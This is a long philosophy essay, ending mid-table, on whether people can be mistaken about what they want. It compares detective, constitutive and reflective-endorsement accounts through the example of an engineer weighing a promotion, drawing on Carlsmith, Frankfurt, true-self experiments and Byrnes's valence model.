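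Byrne thinks that people usually learn what they want by looking away from themselves. This works well for belief, because I can answer "Do I believe it's raining?" by considering whether it is raining. Finkelstein doubted that there was any similar question for desire. Byrne's answer is to ask whether the thing is desirable. Someone who has to choose between a sushi bar and an Indian restaurant thinks about the food, the décor and the trip across town, and then says which she wants. Byrne states the rule as follows:

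*If φ-ing is a desirable option, believe that you want to φ.*

"Desirable" here means something like pleasant or excellent, not "best". A diner who prefers the Indian restaurant may also want to go to the sushi bar, her second choice. And if she dislikes both cuisines and finds her companion boring, the Indian restaurant may be the best available option even though she doesn't want to go there.

The rule can lead people to false beliefs about what they want. Byrne imagines lying miserably on a sofa while knowing that a bike ride by the river would be lovely. He doesn't want to go, but if he applied the rule, he would conclude that he did. He says he wouldn't apply it, because he knows he intends to stay on the sofa even though staying there is neither desirable nor better than cycling. If he wanted to ride, nothing would be stopping him. Outside cases like this, he thinks that what people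 find desirable and what they want tend to match, so the rule is reliable but not infallible.

This fits a detective view well, because the judgement that cycling is desirable and the desire to cycle are different states, and one can occur without the other. But Byrne leaves open whether they correspond only contingently or because of what it is to desire something or to be rational, so his method alone doesn't show that wants are independent of evaluations.

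Lauren Ashwell, in *Knowing Our Desires*, argues that we often can't tell whether we want something just by considering whether it is desirable. She can see a reason to burn the family photographs on a freezing night, but she knows that she has no wish to. Her dentist can convince her that flossing is desirable without making her want to floss. She considers a revised view, on which we rely on how things strike us instead of on what we judge. Chocolate cake, for example, looks tasty to someone who wants it, much as it looks brown. She finds this inadequate too, because people can like a thing without feeling any motivation to get it, and the way the cake looks seems to go with the liking rather than the motivation. To know whether she feels motivated to get the cake, she has to pay attention to the motivation itself.

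The photographs are a weak counterexample, since Byrne isn't talking about options that are merely desirable in some respect. Roche (2023) makes this explicit in *Introspection, transparency, and desire* by requiring a judgement that the thing is desirable all things considered. Ashwell also points out that children recognise at about two and a half that different people want different things, well before they see that people can have different beliefs. If desirability looked to them like a property of the object, she says, we would expect them to assume that everyone shared their desires. But children might learn from squabbles over toys that other people want different things, and still find out what they themselves want by looking at the toys.

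The dentist case is harder to answer. Roche replies that judgements of desirability and desires usually have common causes, so they match often enough for the method to work. His love of philosophy, for example, makes him both want to watch a television series about personal identity and think it desirable to watch it. When they don't match, other evidence can override the method. Roche describes Sinclair, who has decided that he must quit smoking and judges that a cigarette would be undesirable. But he keeps checking the time until his break, keeps picturing a cigarette, and hears himself think "I need a cigarette". From this he can infer that he wants one. Roche suggests that this might be an urge rather than a desire, but he doesn't insist on it. His defence preserves Byrne's method for easy cases, but in difficult ones it relies largely on the self-attention that Ashwell and Lawlor describe.

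### Relieved not to get it

Suppose the engineer applies for the job, asks for references and spends three weeks preparing for the interview, but feels nothing whenever she pictures herself in the new office. Then the job goes to someone else and she is relieved. Did she want it?

On the action account, she wanted it, and if she now says that she never did, she is wrong. On the pleasure account, her relief suggests that she wanted not to get it, so the ranking that kept her working was the reverse of what she wanted. On Schroeder's theory, the answer depends on how her brain treats the prospect, and her numbness and relief are only evidence of that. Schwitzgebel could say that she has only part of the profile of wanting it, so neither "she wanted it" nor "she didn't" is quite right.

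She may have been relieved because three weeks of strain were over, in which case she would have been relieved to get the job too. If getting the job would have disappointed her, that is much stronger evidence that she didn't want it. Her numbness could also have little to do with the job, since a depressed person may feel nothing even at the thought of things she would normally be said to want. Schwitzgebel's dispositions hold only under normal conditions, so if she was depressed, her lack of feeling would be weaker evidence that she didn't want the job.

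Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed to try to get it, and anyone who does a thing voluntarily wanted to do it. In the other sense, to want something is to be genuinely attracted to it. It appeals to the person, and she tends to view the prospect with pleasure or enthusiasm.

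Heathwood takes an example from Justin Gosling, who is about to go out for a walk when he gets a note from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company. He visits the man, with a sinking heart, and later says that he didn't want to go at all. Someone might object that he was free to take his walk, so he must have wanted to visit the man more than he wanted to walk. Both remarks sound true, and Heathwood thinks they are, because "want" has a different sense in each.

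In Heathwood's terms, the engineer had a behavioural desire for the promotion but no attraction to it, and her relief suggests that she was attracted to staying where she was. He adds that the two senses of "desire" could instead refer to two dimensions of a single desire, its influence on the will and its emotional force. On either description, the question of how much she wanted the promotion has two answers, so a single rating can't record both.

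The distinction also shows where her evaluator could have gone wrong. Heathwood defines the strength of a behavioural desire by what the person would choose, so the option she would pick is the one she wants most. If her automatic ranking determines her choices, it can't misrepresent her behavioural desires. It can differ from her attractions, but that isn't always an error. Gosling ranks the visit first while knowing that it doesn't appeal to him, so he isn't mistaken about anything.

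A rating can be wrong about what attracts the engineer only if it is meant to represent what attracts her. Her thought "I'd love this job" is meant to do that, and it is wrong. Her automatic ranking led her to the interview, but it isn't clear that it was meant to track attraction. Without a reason to think so, the case shows that she can be mistaken about her attractions, but not that the process driving her choices is mistaken.

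Heathwood, whose interest is in well-being, argues that only satisfying desires of attraction makes a person's life go better. He discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. Turning one on does the man no good. Someone could accept this and still think that he wants the radios on, because what counts as wanting something may be a separate question from what makes a person's life go better.

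### Why take her word for it?

We normally accept what people say about their wants. If wants are dispositions that people have to detect, this needs explaining, since we don't show the same trust when they predict how they would behave in a fire. Peterson turns the problem into three claims that can't all be true:

- All desires are dispositions.
- We have privileged access to some of our desires.
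- We don't have privileged access to any disposition.

He uses "privileged access" to mean very secure knowledge that a person gets in a way that nobody else could use to learn the same thing about her. In his example, Carson's car has broken down in the Nevada desert during a heat wave. Carson runs out of water and judges that he wants some, without having to observe himself looking for it. The claim about dispositions comes from Brie Gertler, who argues that what we would do or feel in new circumstances depends partly on things that introspection can't reach. We may have to infer what we would do or feel from our past behavior, which other people can do too.

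Peterson's solution is to keep the idea that we detect our desires but deny that they are all dispositions. He thinks that desires have a distinctive feel, which he calls attraction, and that we know them by it. This works well for Carson's thirst, but less well for a person's wish for her friends to be healthy, which she seems to keep even when she is busy with her tax return and feels nothing about them.

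A detective theorist could instead question Gertler's argument. A chemist can tell that a crystal will dissolve by recognising what it is made of, without seeing it dissolve. Similarly, a person's brain might respond to whatever state underlies her disposition and produce the belief that she wants water, without her working out what she would do. No one else could learn what she wants in this way. Whether people have such a mechanism for a desire as complicated as wanting to run a department is an empirical question, and the argument about dispositions doesn't settle it.

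Byrne replies by questioning how much authority people really have about their own minds. He separates having a special way of knowing one's mind from being especially reliable about it. People have their own way of telling that they are anxious or depressed, but they aren't always good at it. We also trust Jim, the office worker, more when he says he wants a cup of tea than when he says he wants to become chief executive. We would expect this if he were detecting his wants, because he has had plenty of practice with tea and none with running companies. If saying that he wanted something guaranteed that he did, it would be harder to explain why we trust him less about wanting to be chief executive.

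Some philosophers will object that first-person authority is more than a good track record. *First-Person Authority* (2009) discusses a dilemma about how a materialist can allow that people are incorrigible about their own mental states, and finds materialist accounts of introspection an unsatisfactory way out. Finkelstein thinks we should instead understand the authority of someone who says "I'm happy" by attending to how her words express her happiness. In *Expressivism, Self-Knowledge, and Describing One's Experiences*, Vaaja (2014) defends an expressivism that keeps what he takes to be right in both detectivism and its constitutive rival.

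A detective theorist can accept some of this. Carson's croaked "I want water" may express his thirst, which would explain why it would be silly to ask him how he knows. But when Katherine says "I want another child" after months of wondering, a friend could sensibly ask how she worked it out, and she would have an answer.

### When the dispositions conflict

A more damaging objection is that there may be nothing to detect in the cases where people most want to know. Schwitzgebel describes a dieter in front of a chocolate cake. He feels the urge to reach for it, but he also looks away, tells himself he shouldn't, and sincerely says he wants to refrain. Schwitzgebel thinks we can treat him like a person with some extraverted habits and some introverted ones. It isn't quite right to say that he wants the cake, or that he doesn't. If the engineer is like this, there is no truth about whether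 she wants the promotion for her evaluator to miss.

Some cases are clear even if others are borderline. Some people are definitely extraverts, and Ethan definitely wants the truck. Even the dieter can be wrong about himself. He reaches for the cake and feels regret afterwards, so he is wrong if he says that it doesn't tempt him. But the simple question of whether he wants it may have no true answer. If it has none, a rating that gives the cake one definite score would be wrong in an unusual way, because no other definite score would be right.

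Some philosophers would say that a fact underlies the dieter's mixture of urges and resolutions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend the view that attitudes are representations stored in the mind, and argue that this explains some psychological findings better than dispositions do. They mainly discuss belief, but if desires are stored too, the dieter's urges and resolutions are evidence of what his mind has stored, which could be quite definite. Schwitzgebel objects that stored items should have a definite number, but it makes no sense to ask exactly how many desires someone has. A defender could say that the mind stores some desires and works out the rest as needed, but Schwitzgebel thinks we have no useful way to distinguish the two.

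It may be simpler to say that the dieter has two desires. *Desires and Dispositions* (Ashwell, 2009) argues that philosophers have overlooked the possibility of conflicting dispositions to behave. If the dieter is disposed to eat the cake and also disposed to avoid it, he can detect each desire, and he can be wrong about either. The engineer could likewise want both the promotion and to stay where she is. The question of which she wants more might still have no answer. Lawlor notices that people rarely rest content with "I'm just ambivalent", because they or others soon ask which they want more. Such questions give Katherine a reason to make up her mind, but they aren't evidence that she had already done so.

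## The view that wants answer to reflective endorsement

If the engineer has no settled disposition for her evaluator to get wrong, an endorsement theorist can still say that she has misjudged what she wants, but a detective theorist can't. On the endorsement view, the rating she gives an option x today, E0(x), is wrong if it differs from E*(x), the rating she herself would give it after reflecting well.

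Suppose she rates the promotion above her old job but would reverse the order after a month of careful thought. She may show no sign of this now as she eagerly pursues the promotion and daydreams about the new office. Her readiness to change her mind is a disposition of a sort, but it isn't part of Schwitzgebel's profile of wanting, and it will never show if she never thinks the matter over. The view applies most simply to snap ratings that a little more thought would correct, but it also applies to ratings she has held for years.

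### Whose verdict counts

For Harry Frankfurt, people endorse or reject their desires by having desires about them. Sider explains Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that leads them to act, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to be his will. If he acts on the craving, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. A "wanton" addict could have the same two first-order desires without caring which one became his will.

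Frankfurt was explaining free will, so using his account to settle what the addict wants extends it. On the extended account, the automatic process that ranks the drug first is wrong by the addict's own standard, even though he is fully aware of both desires. He already has the second-order volition, so we don't need to imagine him reflecting for a month. But because the account doesn't require reflection, a second-order volition that he formed hastily or took from someone else counts as much as one he considered carefully.

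It is also unclear why the second-order desire should win. Gary Watson objected that it is just one more desire in the conflict, with no special authority to settle it. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, raises the same problem with the case of Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, but they may do so because sadism is bad, not because the wish is about another desire.

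Watson proposed separating what a person values from what moves her. She values what she judges, on calm reflection, to be worth pursuing. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) illustrates the distinction with a frustrated parent who wants to treat her child fairly and sometimes also wants to scream. She values the fairness but not the screaming. People can also value something without being moved to pursue it. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith quotes Michael Stocker on people in despair, who can see all the good to be won and lack any desire to pursue it. Smith thinks that a person who judges something desirable and isn't moved at all is to that extent irrational. So values and motives normally go together, though either can occur alone.

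On Watson's account, a calm judgement about what is worthwhile can correct an urge. But the engineer may have absorbed that judgement from ambitious parents and never examined it. To find fault with it, we have to ask what she would value in better conditions.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (2009) proposes that values are exactly the things we would be inclined to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have imagined the thing as fully and vividly as we can. The engineer would have to imagine sitting in budget meetings while other people designed bridges. If she then wanted to want the promotion, it would be a value for her. Lewis also asks who "we" are, because his definition isn't automatically about one person. For it to apply to the engineer's wants, "we" has to mean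 just her.

On this version, a person can score an outcome wrongly even when they forecast it correctly. Carlsmith imagines Denny, who can spend $10,000 on a grand piano or donate it to a charity that distributes malaria nets. Denny knows that the donation would save several lives in expectation, but he is inclined to buy the piano. If he vividly imagined what saving those lives means, he would want to donate. He would score the outcome differently without learning any new fact about it.

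In Peter Railton's version, a person's good is what an adviser, a fully informed and fully rational version of her, would want her actual self to want. In his 1986 paper "Moral Realism", a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The adviser has to consider the actual person's position because the two may need different things. An engineer who knew everything about management would not need a management course, but she might well want her actual self to take one.

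Lonnie, however, wants to feel better and has wrongly predicted what milk will do, so even a strict constitutive theorist could agree that he has made a mistake. Carlsmith suspects that the endorsement view is appealing partly because cases like this one make it look like a harmless extension of getting the facts right. It is much more controversial to say that reflection should decide between the engineer's pride in her designs and her loyalty to her department when she is wrong about neither.

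### A constitutive view at one remove?

By definition, E* can't be wrong. Carlsmith calls the general view idealizing subjectivism. On this view, a thing is valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, she would have certain favourable attitudes towards it after some idealizing procedure. The "because" means that her attitudes explain the thing's value. Carlsmith is writing about what a person should value, but the same "because" applies to wants. This looks like the constitutive view applied after reflection. Once the engineer has finished reflecting, whatever seems right to her is right, so Wittgenstein's complaint about the diarist applies to her too.

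An endorsement theorist can reply that the strong constitutive claim was about ratings people actually have, and nobody has E*. If the engineer reflects for a weekend, she ends up with a new rating, E1, which can be wrong just as E0 could, since a longer or better reflection might overturn it. Checking one standard against another has to end somewhere, and here it ends with E*. Ratings can still be wrong by that standard, just as a player can break the rules of chess even though the rules are neither an accurate nor an inaccurate description of the game.

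The reply works for every rating the engineer will ever give, so it separates the two views in practice. It works less well at the end of reflection. Carlsmith imagines someone who holds that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and who now has full information. When she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in her present situation. But in that situation she would try to do what she should, which returns her to her original question. Carlsmith allows that a version based on desires might escape this circle, because a desire can arise without her deciding on it.

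It is also hard to say where reflection ends. Someone might propose that the engineer wants whatever ten copies of her would want after thinking about it for a thousand years and checking every step. Carlsmith asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. The choice matters because E* is supposed to make it true that she wants the promotion, so a different stopping point could give her different wants. If E* were only a way of finding out what she wants, we could stop when further checking was no longer worth the trouble.

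Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot that maximizes paperclips because its programmers wrote that goal into a slot. We could make Clippy much smarter and check that the slot hadn't changed. But we could also find out what Clippy wants by reading the slot, without any reflection, so the detective view would be right about Clippy. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot. If he is right, we can't check anything in the engineer to tell whether reflection has preserved her wants or replaced them.

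### When the order of reflection matters

Suppose that before she decides, the engineer plans to read the memoir of a great bridge designer and talk to colleagues who badly need a competent manager. The memoir makes her old job more attractive, and the colleagues make the promotion more attractive. Whichever she does first adds 3 points to the option it favours and makes her less receptive to the second, which adds only 1. If she reads the memoir first, her colleagues' troubles sound like a threat to her drawing time, and if she hears about those troubles first, the memoir seems a little self-indulgent.

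| | Promotion | Old job |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 | 5 |
| After the memoir, then the colleagues | 7 | 8 |
| After the colleagues, then the memoir | 9 | 6 |

She ends up with the same information in either order and makes no error of logic. But her ranking today, which puts the promotion first, is wrong by the standard of one order and right by that of the other. Carlsmith thinks idealized reflection could depend on its path in this way, since much of real life does. People meet someone who loves the Stoics, read Seneca, and end up with values they wouldn't have had if they had met someone else.

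An endorsement theorist could accept several standards and say that the engineer wants the promotion relative to one order of reflection but not relative to the other. That is coherent, but it doesn't tell her whether to apply. The theorist could instead say that there is no fact about which job she wants more unless every good order of reflection gives the same result. This is close to Baker's view of unsettled wants, and it means that the endorsement view, like the detective view, gives no answer in the cases where people most want one.

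Combining the orders doesn't help unless we can justify the way of combining them. If we average the numbers, the promotion wins by 8 to 7. If we count each order as one vote, the result is a tie. The engineer could choose between these methods herself, but she may be as torn about them as she is about the jobs. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to settle that disagreement by using the best voting procedure.

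The order she uses can easily lead her to approve of it, which is a problem for the view that she should use whichever order she would approve of after reflecting. If she reads the memoir first and comes to care most about design, she may well be glad that she read it first. Carlsmith points out that a brainwasher could turn someone into a paperclip maximizer who looked back on the brainwashing as enlightenment. So people's approval of how they reached their present ratings is very weak evidence that those ratings are better than their old ones.

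She can still be wrong about what she wants. Suppose she has a third option, a job selling insurance, which she would rate at 2 in either order. If she rates it at 9 today because she has just met a charming recruiter, she is wrong by both standards. Carlsmith makes the same point with the example of eating as many bricks as possible. His possible idealized selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would endorse that, so it would be a mistake for him. The endorsement view is therefore most useful for ruling options out, since what it implies about two respectable jobs may depend on which book she read first.

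### Correcting a want or creating one

Even if every path of reflection led to the same want, reflection might have produced that want rather than revealed it. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A man who thinks of himself as an altruist learns that it would convert him too. If good reflection includes reading everything, then E* is the egoist's rating and the man's present concern for other people is a mistake. He would agree after reading the novel, but beforehand he might reasonably describe it as brainwashing.

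The obvious response is to exclude influences of the wrong kind. We might exclude any influence that would work regardless of its content, such as that of an orator who could convince his audience of anything. But people become attached to their home towns in much the same way. They would have become attached to a different town if they had grown up there, and few of us think of that as a distortion. The test also wouldn't exclude the egoist novel, because its influence depends on its content.

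Detective theorists have a principled way to tell correction from conversion, even if they can't always apply it. If the altruist was disposed towards egoism all along, reflection corrects him; otherwise, it converts him. Endorsement theorists hoped to do without any such separate fact about what he wants, so they can't use this test. They need another account of what makes a change an improvement, and Carlsmith argues that any detailed account brings in values of its own. For example, preferring what someone endorses when calm to what he endorses when emotional, or an empathetic adviser to a detached one, already involves a value judgment.

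The problem gets worse as the idealized self gets more remote. Having full information would require a mind far larger than a human one, and Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version recommends a world full of tiny mirror-like machines and patterns of light, computing something he has no concept for. He would rather create a world of happy puppies. The giant mind tells him this would be a terrible mistake, and by hypothesis he would agree if he became that mind. He doubts whether that hypothetical agreement settles anything about what is good relative to him as he is now.

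Carlsmith concludes that a person can't always be trying to match her idealized self. Her hypothetical selves are advisers, and she has to decide how far to trust each one. He mentions a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, along with the parts of him that would have produced it.

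This is plausible as a claim about authority. If the engineer learns that a month in a monastery would leave her indifferent to bridges, she needn't become indifferent now. But it weakens the endorsement view as an account of error. If she may accept or reject what her reflective self would say, a difference between E0 and E* doesn't by itself show that E0 is wrong. We also need to know that she accepts that kind of reflection as a test, or would be unreasonable not to. Many people accept some tests in advance, such as sleeping on a decision. If the engineer has agreed to sleep on it and changes her mind in the morning, she has good reason to call last night's rating a mistake.

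### Experiments on the "true self"

Philosophers who favour endorsement often rely on examples like the unwilling addict, in which it seems obvious that the craving isn't what he really wants. Newman, Knobe and colleagues have tested what makes this seem obvious. They usually ask people about a character's "true self" or what he "values" rather than directly about his wants, but their results still bear on these examples.

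In one experiment, Newman and colleagues gave 54 undergraduates a story about a man called Jim, using materials from an earlier study by Knobe and Erica Roedder. Half read that Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels an urge to discriminate, acts on it, and wishes he could stop. The other half read the reverse, in which Jim believes in advancing his own race and wishes he could stop feeling drawn to equality. Jim rejects his urge in both stories, so if valuing requires reflective approval, he doesn't value what the urge draws him towards in either one.

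The students saw it differently. They rated the claim that Jim "actually values" what he feels drawn to, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). The average was 4.41 when he felt drawn to equality and 6.63 when he felt drawn to discrimination. They were also more willing to say that his true self drew him towards equality (4.07) than towards discrimination (5.63). Their ratings of his feelings and beliefs hardly differed between the stories. The true-self ratings statistically accounted for part of the difference in what the students said Jim valued, though this kind of analysis can't by itself establish that one judgement caused the other.

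What counts as good depends on who is judging. Newman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some participants read about a man who felt distaste for homosexuality but, on reflection, found it acceptable. Others read about a man who desired other men but, on reflection, thought homosexuality was wrong. Liberals tended to see the accepting belief as part of the man's true self and the disapproving belief as outside it, while conservatives tended to do the opposite.

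Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two related studies, which had 130 and 201 participants, with 803 Americans online. In one of the studies, people read about characters who had changed for better or worse, for instance as parents, and rated on a nine-point scale how true the new behaviour was to the character's deepest self. Good changes averaged 6.81, bad ones 5.23, and morally neutral ones, such as switching from dogs to cats, 5.74.

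The other study used changes that appeal to one political side, such as an atheist becoming religious or someone who denied global warming coming to support the environment. Participants rated how much each change was due to the person's true self emerging.

| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

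The interaction between the participants' politics and the direction of the change was much larger than in the original study, with a partial eta squared of 0.35 against 0.04. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that an effect accounts for once the other effects are set aside. The pattern is only a tendency, since conservatives still rated the liberal changes above the middle of the scale. The characters in this study had simply changed, with no conflict between reflection and urges like the one in the stories about Jim.

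Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that rejecting a desire doesn't by itself put it outside the true self. He asks readers to imagine one Sandra who craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and another who has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it to fit in with her friends. The second Sandra rejects her aversion, but Knobe thinks people still count it as part of her true self because avoiding heroin is good. He thinks the classic example of the addict misleads us because the desire the addict rejects happens to be a bad one.

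An endorsement theorist can reply that the second Sandra wants to fit in, and that we may well doubt her wish to use heroin would survive careful thought. The students may also have thought that the racist Jim had picked up his beliefs from the racist culture around him and would drop them if he reflected properly. They would then have been estimating E*, on the natural assumption that good reflection leads to equality. The questions about Jim's present beliefs can't rule this out. But if people judge this way, liberals and conservatives each expect reflection to bring the same man to their own side. At least one side must be wrong about him, so an onlooker's confidence about what someone would endorse on reflection is poor evidence of what he wants.

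Knobe's last case tries to remove morality from the example. A third Sandra has to choose between two college majors, A and B. She stays up at night reading about A and writing about it in her journal, but whenever she thinks it over, she concludes that she should study B. Knobe says most people place the desire for A in her true self, though he gives no figures. If he is right, people side with her urge against her considered judgement when neither major is morally better. They may be treating the late nights as evidence of a settled interest, as a detective theorist would. They may also suspect that Sandra hasn't yet thought it through well enough, and that with more time she would stop seeing her nights with A as a mistake.

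## Mistakes by an evaluator's own standard

Someone who knows how to add can still get a restaurant bill wrong because she forgot to carry a one. We can call this a mistake without imagining a wiser version of her. A constitutive theorist can say something similar about wants. The evaluator sets the standard for what a person wants, but it has limited time, memory and attention for applying that standard. Any single rating can therefore be a performance error, which is a failure to meet the evaluator's own standard.

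Under this compromise, a rating can be wrong, but still nothing outside the evaluator determines what a person wants. It also requires less than idealised reflection does, because correcting a slip shouldn't give the engineer any concerns she didn't already have. But the theorist now has to say what the standard is, and usually has only the ratings as evidence.

### Ranking in a circle

Suppose the engineer has three options: the promotion (A), her old job (B) and a post at a university (C). On Monday she ranks A over B, on Tuesday B over C, and on Wednesday C over A. Her forecasts are accurate all week, and nothing happens to change what she wants.

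If each rating creates a preference, her preferences run in a circle, but nothing is mistaken. If she would pay £100 for each move to a job she prefers, she could pay to go from C to B, from B to A and from A back to C, and end up where she started, £300 poorer. That loss would not show that any of her preferences is false.

Suppose someone rates job A over B, B over C, and C over A. If her ratings are supposed to form a consistent order, at least one is wrong. Leaving out ties, there are six possible orders. If only C over A is wrong, her order is A, B, C. If only A over B is wrong, it is B, C, A, and if only B over C is wrong, it is C, A, B. Each of the other three orders requires two wrong ratings, so her ratings don't rule out any order. If ties are possible, she might be indifferent between all three jobs, in which case every rating is wrong.

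Probability helps a little in working out her true order. Suppose each comparison has an independent 10% chance of coming out backwards, and we have no prior reason to favour any order. The chance of seeing this circle is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if her true order requires one slip, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if it requires two. Each of the three one-slip orders is therefore nine times as likely as each of the other three. But the one-slip orders are equally likely, and each puts a different job at the top.

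She could repeat the comparisons. If she ranked C over A only three times in ten, and always gave the same results for the other two comparisons, Wednesday's rating would look like the slip. But this assumes that slips are rarer than correct ratings. If she made the same slip every time for the same reason, repeating the comparisons would not distinguish it from a preference.

The theorist also needs a reason to think that consistency is the engineer's own standard and not just an economist's. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave people incentives to report which rules they wanted their decisions to follow. These included standard axioms of choice such as transitivity, which forbids circular preferences like hers. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many changed their choices to fit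 the rules. According to the online appendix, 60% endorsed all six axioms, while 64.5% endorsed none of the control rules, so most people weren't just agreeing with everything.

That is good evidence that many people regard some of their own choices as mistakes. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both this method and its main rival as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching", and people who have just learned a rule and seen themselves break it may feel some pressure to follow it. They could also respond to the conflict by rejecting the rule. If the engineer understands that her ratings run in a circle and is content to leave them that way, the experiment gives no reason to say she has made a mistake.

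### Two seconds and two minutes

A friend asks the engineer whether she would rather run the department or stay where she is. After two seconds she says she would rather run it, but after two minutes she says she would rather stay. She knew the same facts about the job throughout, but in the first two seconds she thought only about the pay and the title. Suppose the pay adds 4 points and the title adds 2, while the meetings subtract 5 and losing her drawing time subtracts 3. She then rates running the department at 6 after two seconds and at −2 after two minutes.

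If her standard is the total of all four, the quick rating is a mistake, like adding up only half the bill. But more time doesn't always help. In two minutes she might count the meetings twice or start worrying about what her friend will think of her, and after two hours she might go back to the promotion. Before we call the quick rating a mistake, we need to know that she spent the extra time applying her standard.

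Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, proposes in the introduction to his *Valence series* (2023) that one part of the brain produces thoughts and another part assigns each thought a number, its valence. A thought with positive valence tends to stay, and if it is a plan, the person is likely to carry it out. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and looks for another.

Valence attaches to a thought about an option rather than to the option itself. Byrnes may find going to the gym appealing when he thinks of it as keeping his New Year's resolution, and unappealing when he thinks of it as going somewhere loud, cold and smelly. The same would be true of the promotion, since "running the department" and "sitting through budget meetings" are different thoughts about the same job.

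This automatic evaluator can make one clear kind of error. Byrnes's *Valence & Normativity* (2023, partly rewritten in June 2026) distinguishes a "valence guess" from the "actual valence". The guess is a prediction of the actual valence, learned from experience. The brain often uses the guess as the actual valence, but innate drives, such as the drive to eat when hungry, can override it. If a hungry person expects an unfamiliar dish to be horrible and it turns out to be delicious, the guess was too low.

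Byrnes thinks the guess is roughly a weighted average of the valences of a thought's parts. This seems to give the wrong result for someone who hates an enemy and loves the thought of fighting him, because the enemy's negative valence should lower the valence of the whole thought. Byrnes suggests that innate social drives override the guess in such cases, though he isn't sure he has worked out all the details.

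In this model, a guess can be wrong about the actual valence, much as a detective theorist thinks a rating can be wrong about a want. But a wrong guess doesn't imply that the person has misjudged a want. When no innate drive overrides the guess, it becomes the actual valence, in what Byrnes calls a "self-fulfilling prophecy", so the guess can't be wrong. The actual valence isn't a report of anything further. Byrnes describes a smoker who, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, likes the thought of a cigarette and dislikes his urge to have one, but neither valence is a misreading of the other.

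A person's behaviour can't show that a valence was wrong. Byrnes says it should feel "almost tautological" that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. That follows from how he defines valence, much as choices can't misrepresent preferences in revealed preference theory.

### Second thoughts from the same source

Byrnes holds that thinking something over consists of having more thoughts, each with its own snap rating, so it is not fundamentally different from making a snap judgement. On this view, the engineer's two-minute answer results from many quick ones, so we can reasonably ask whether it can correct the first.

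Repeating an evaluation can reveal random mistakes but not one that recurs every time, just as measuring a table twice with the same tape can catch a slip of the hand but not a misprinted tape. Suppose each of the engineer's snap ratings independently has a 70% chance of matching her standard. The majority of three ratings will then match it about 78% of the time, and the majority of a larger number will do better. But if she overlooks the same thing every time, further ratings will make her more confident without correcting the mistake.

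Byrnes also gives a reason to doubt that the ratings are independent. He thinks that going back and forth between his resolution and the noisy gym will make the resolution a little less appealing and the noise a little less off-putting, so each comparison changes the ratings that follow. Like Carlsmith, he thinks that the result of deliberation might depend on the path it takes, and he adds that deliberation might cycle endlessly. In that case, the engineer could keep repeating her week of comparisons in her head, and more time wouldn't help.

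Saying a considered answer aloud can introduce another bias. According to Byrnes, when someone announces a goal, what gets rated is mainly the thought of announcing it. The rating then depends heavily on how the announcement will sound to the listener, and less on the consequences of pursuing the goal. If the engineer's friend admires people who turn down power, her slower answer may reflect that admiration more than a better count of the meetings.

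An evaluator can still correct itself, just as an accountant can find her own mistake by adding the column again. But this works only because the column has a right total, and it isn't yet clear what the equivalent is for the engineer.

### Which function is it computing?

Saul Kripke raised a very general version of this problem in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives his main example. Suppose a woman has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where:

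*x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.*

Her past answers fit both addition and quus. If she meant quus, she should have said 5, and 125 is a mistake. She can reply that she is applying the same rule as before. But Kripke, in a passage quoted by Sider, points out that he had given himself "only a finite number of examples" of the rule. Stating the rule in words doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words. Kripke agrees that the sceptic's suggestion is wild, but he wants to know which fact makes it false.

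The problem also arises for machines. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) draws on Kripke's 1984 lecture. Every physical calculator eventually gives a wrong answer or breaks down. What makes it a faulty computer of one function and not a flawless computer of another, whose values include the unexpected answers? Burgess takes Kripke's crucial point to be that malfunctioning is not a physical property. An object malfunctions only when considered as an implementation of a particular program, and it might run a different program perfectly.

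The same is true of the engineer's circle. Suppose she cares about three things and scores each job on them as follows:

| | Pay | Design work | Security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion (A) | 9 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Old job (B) | 5 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| University (C) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

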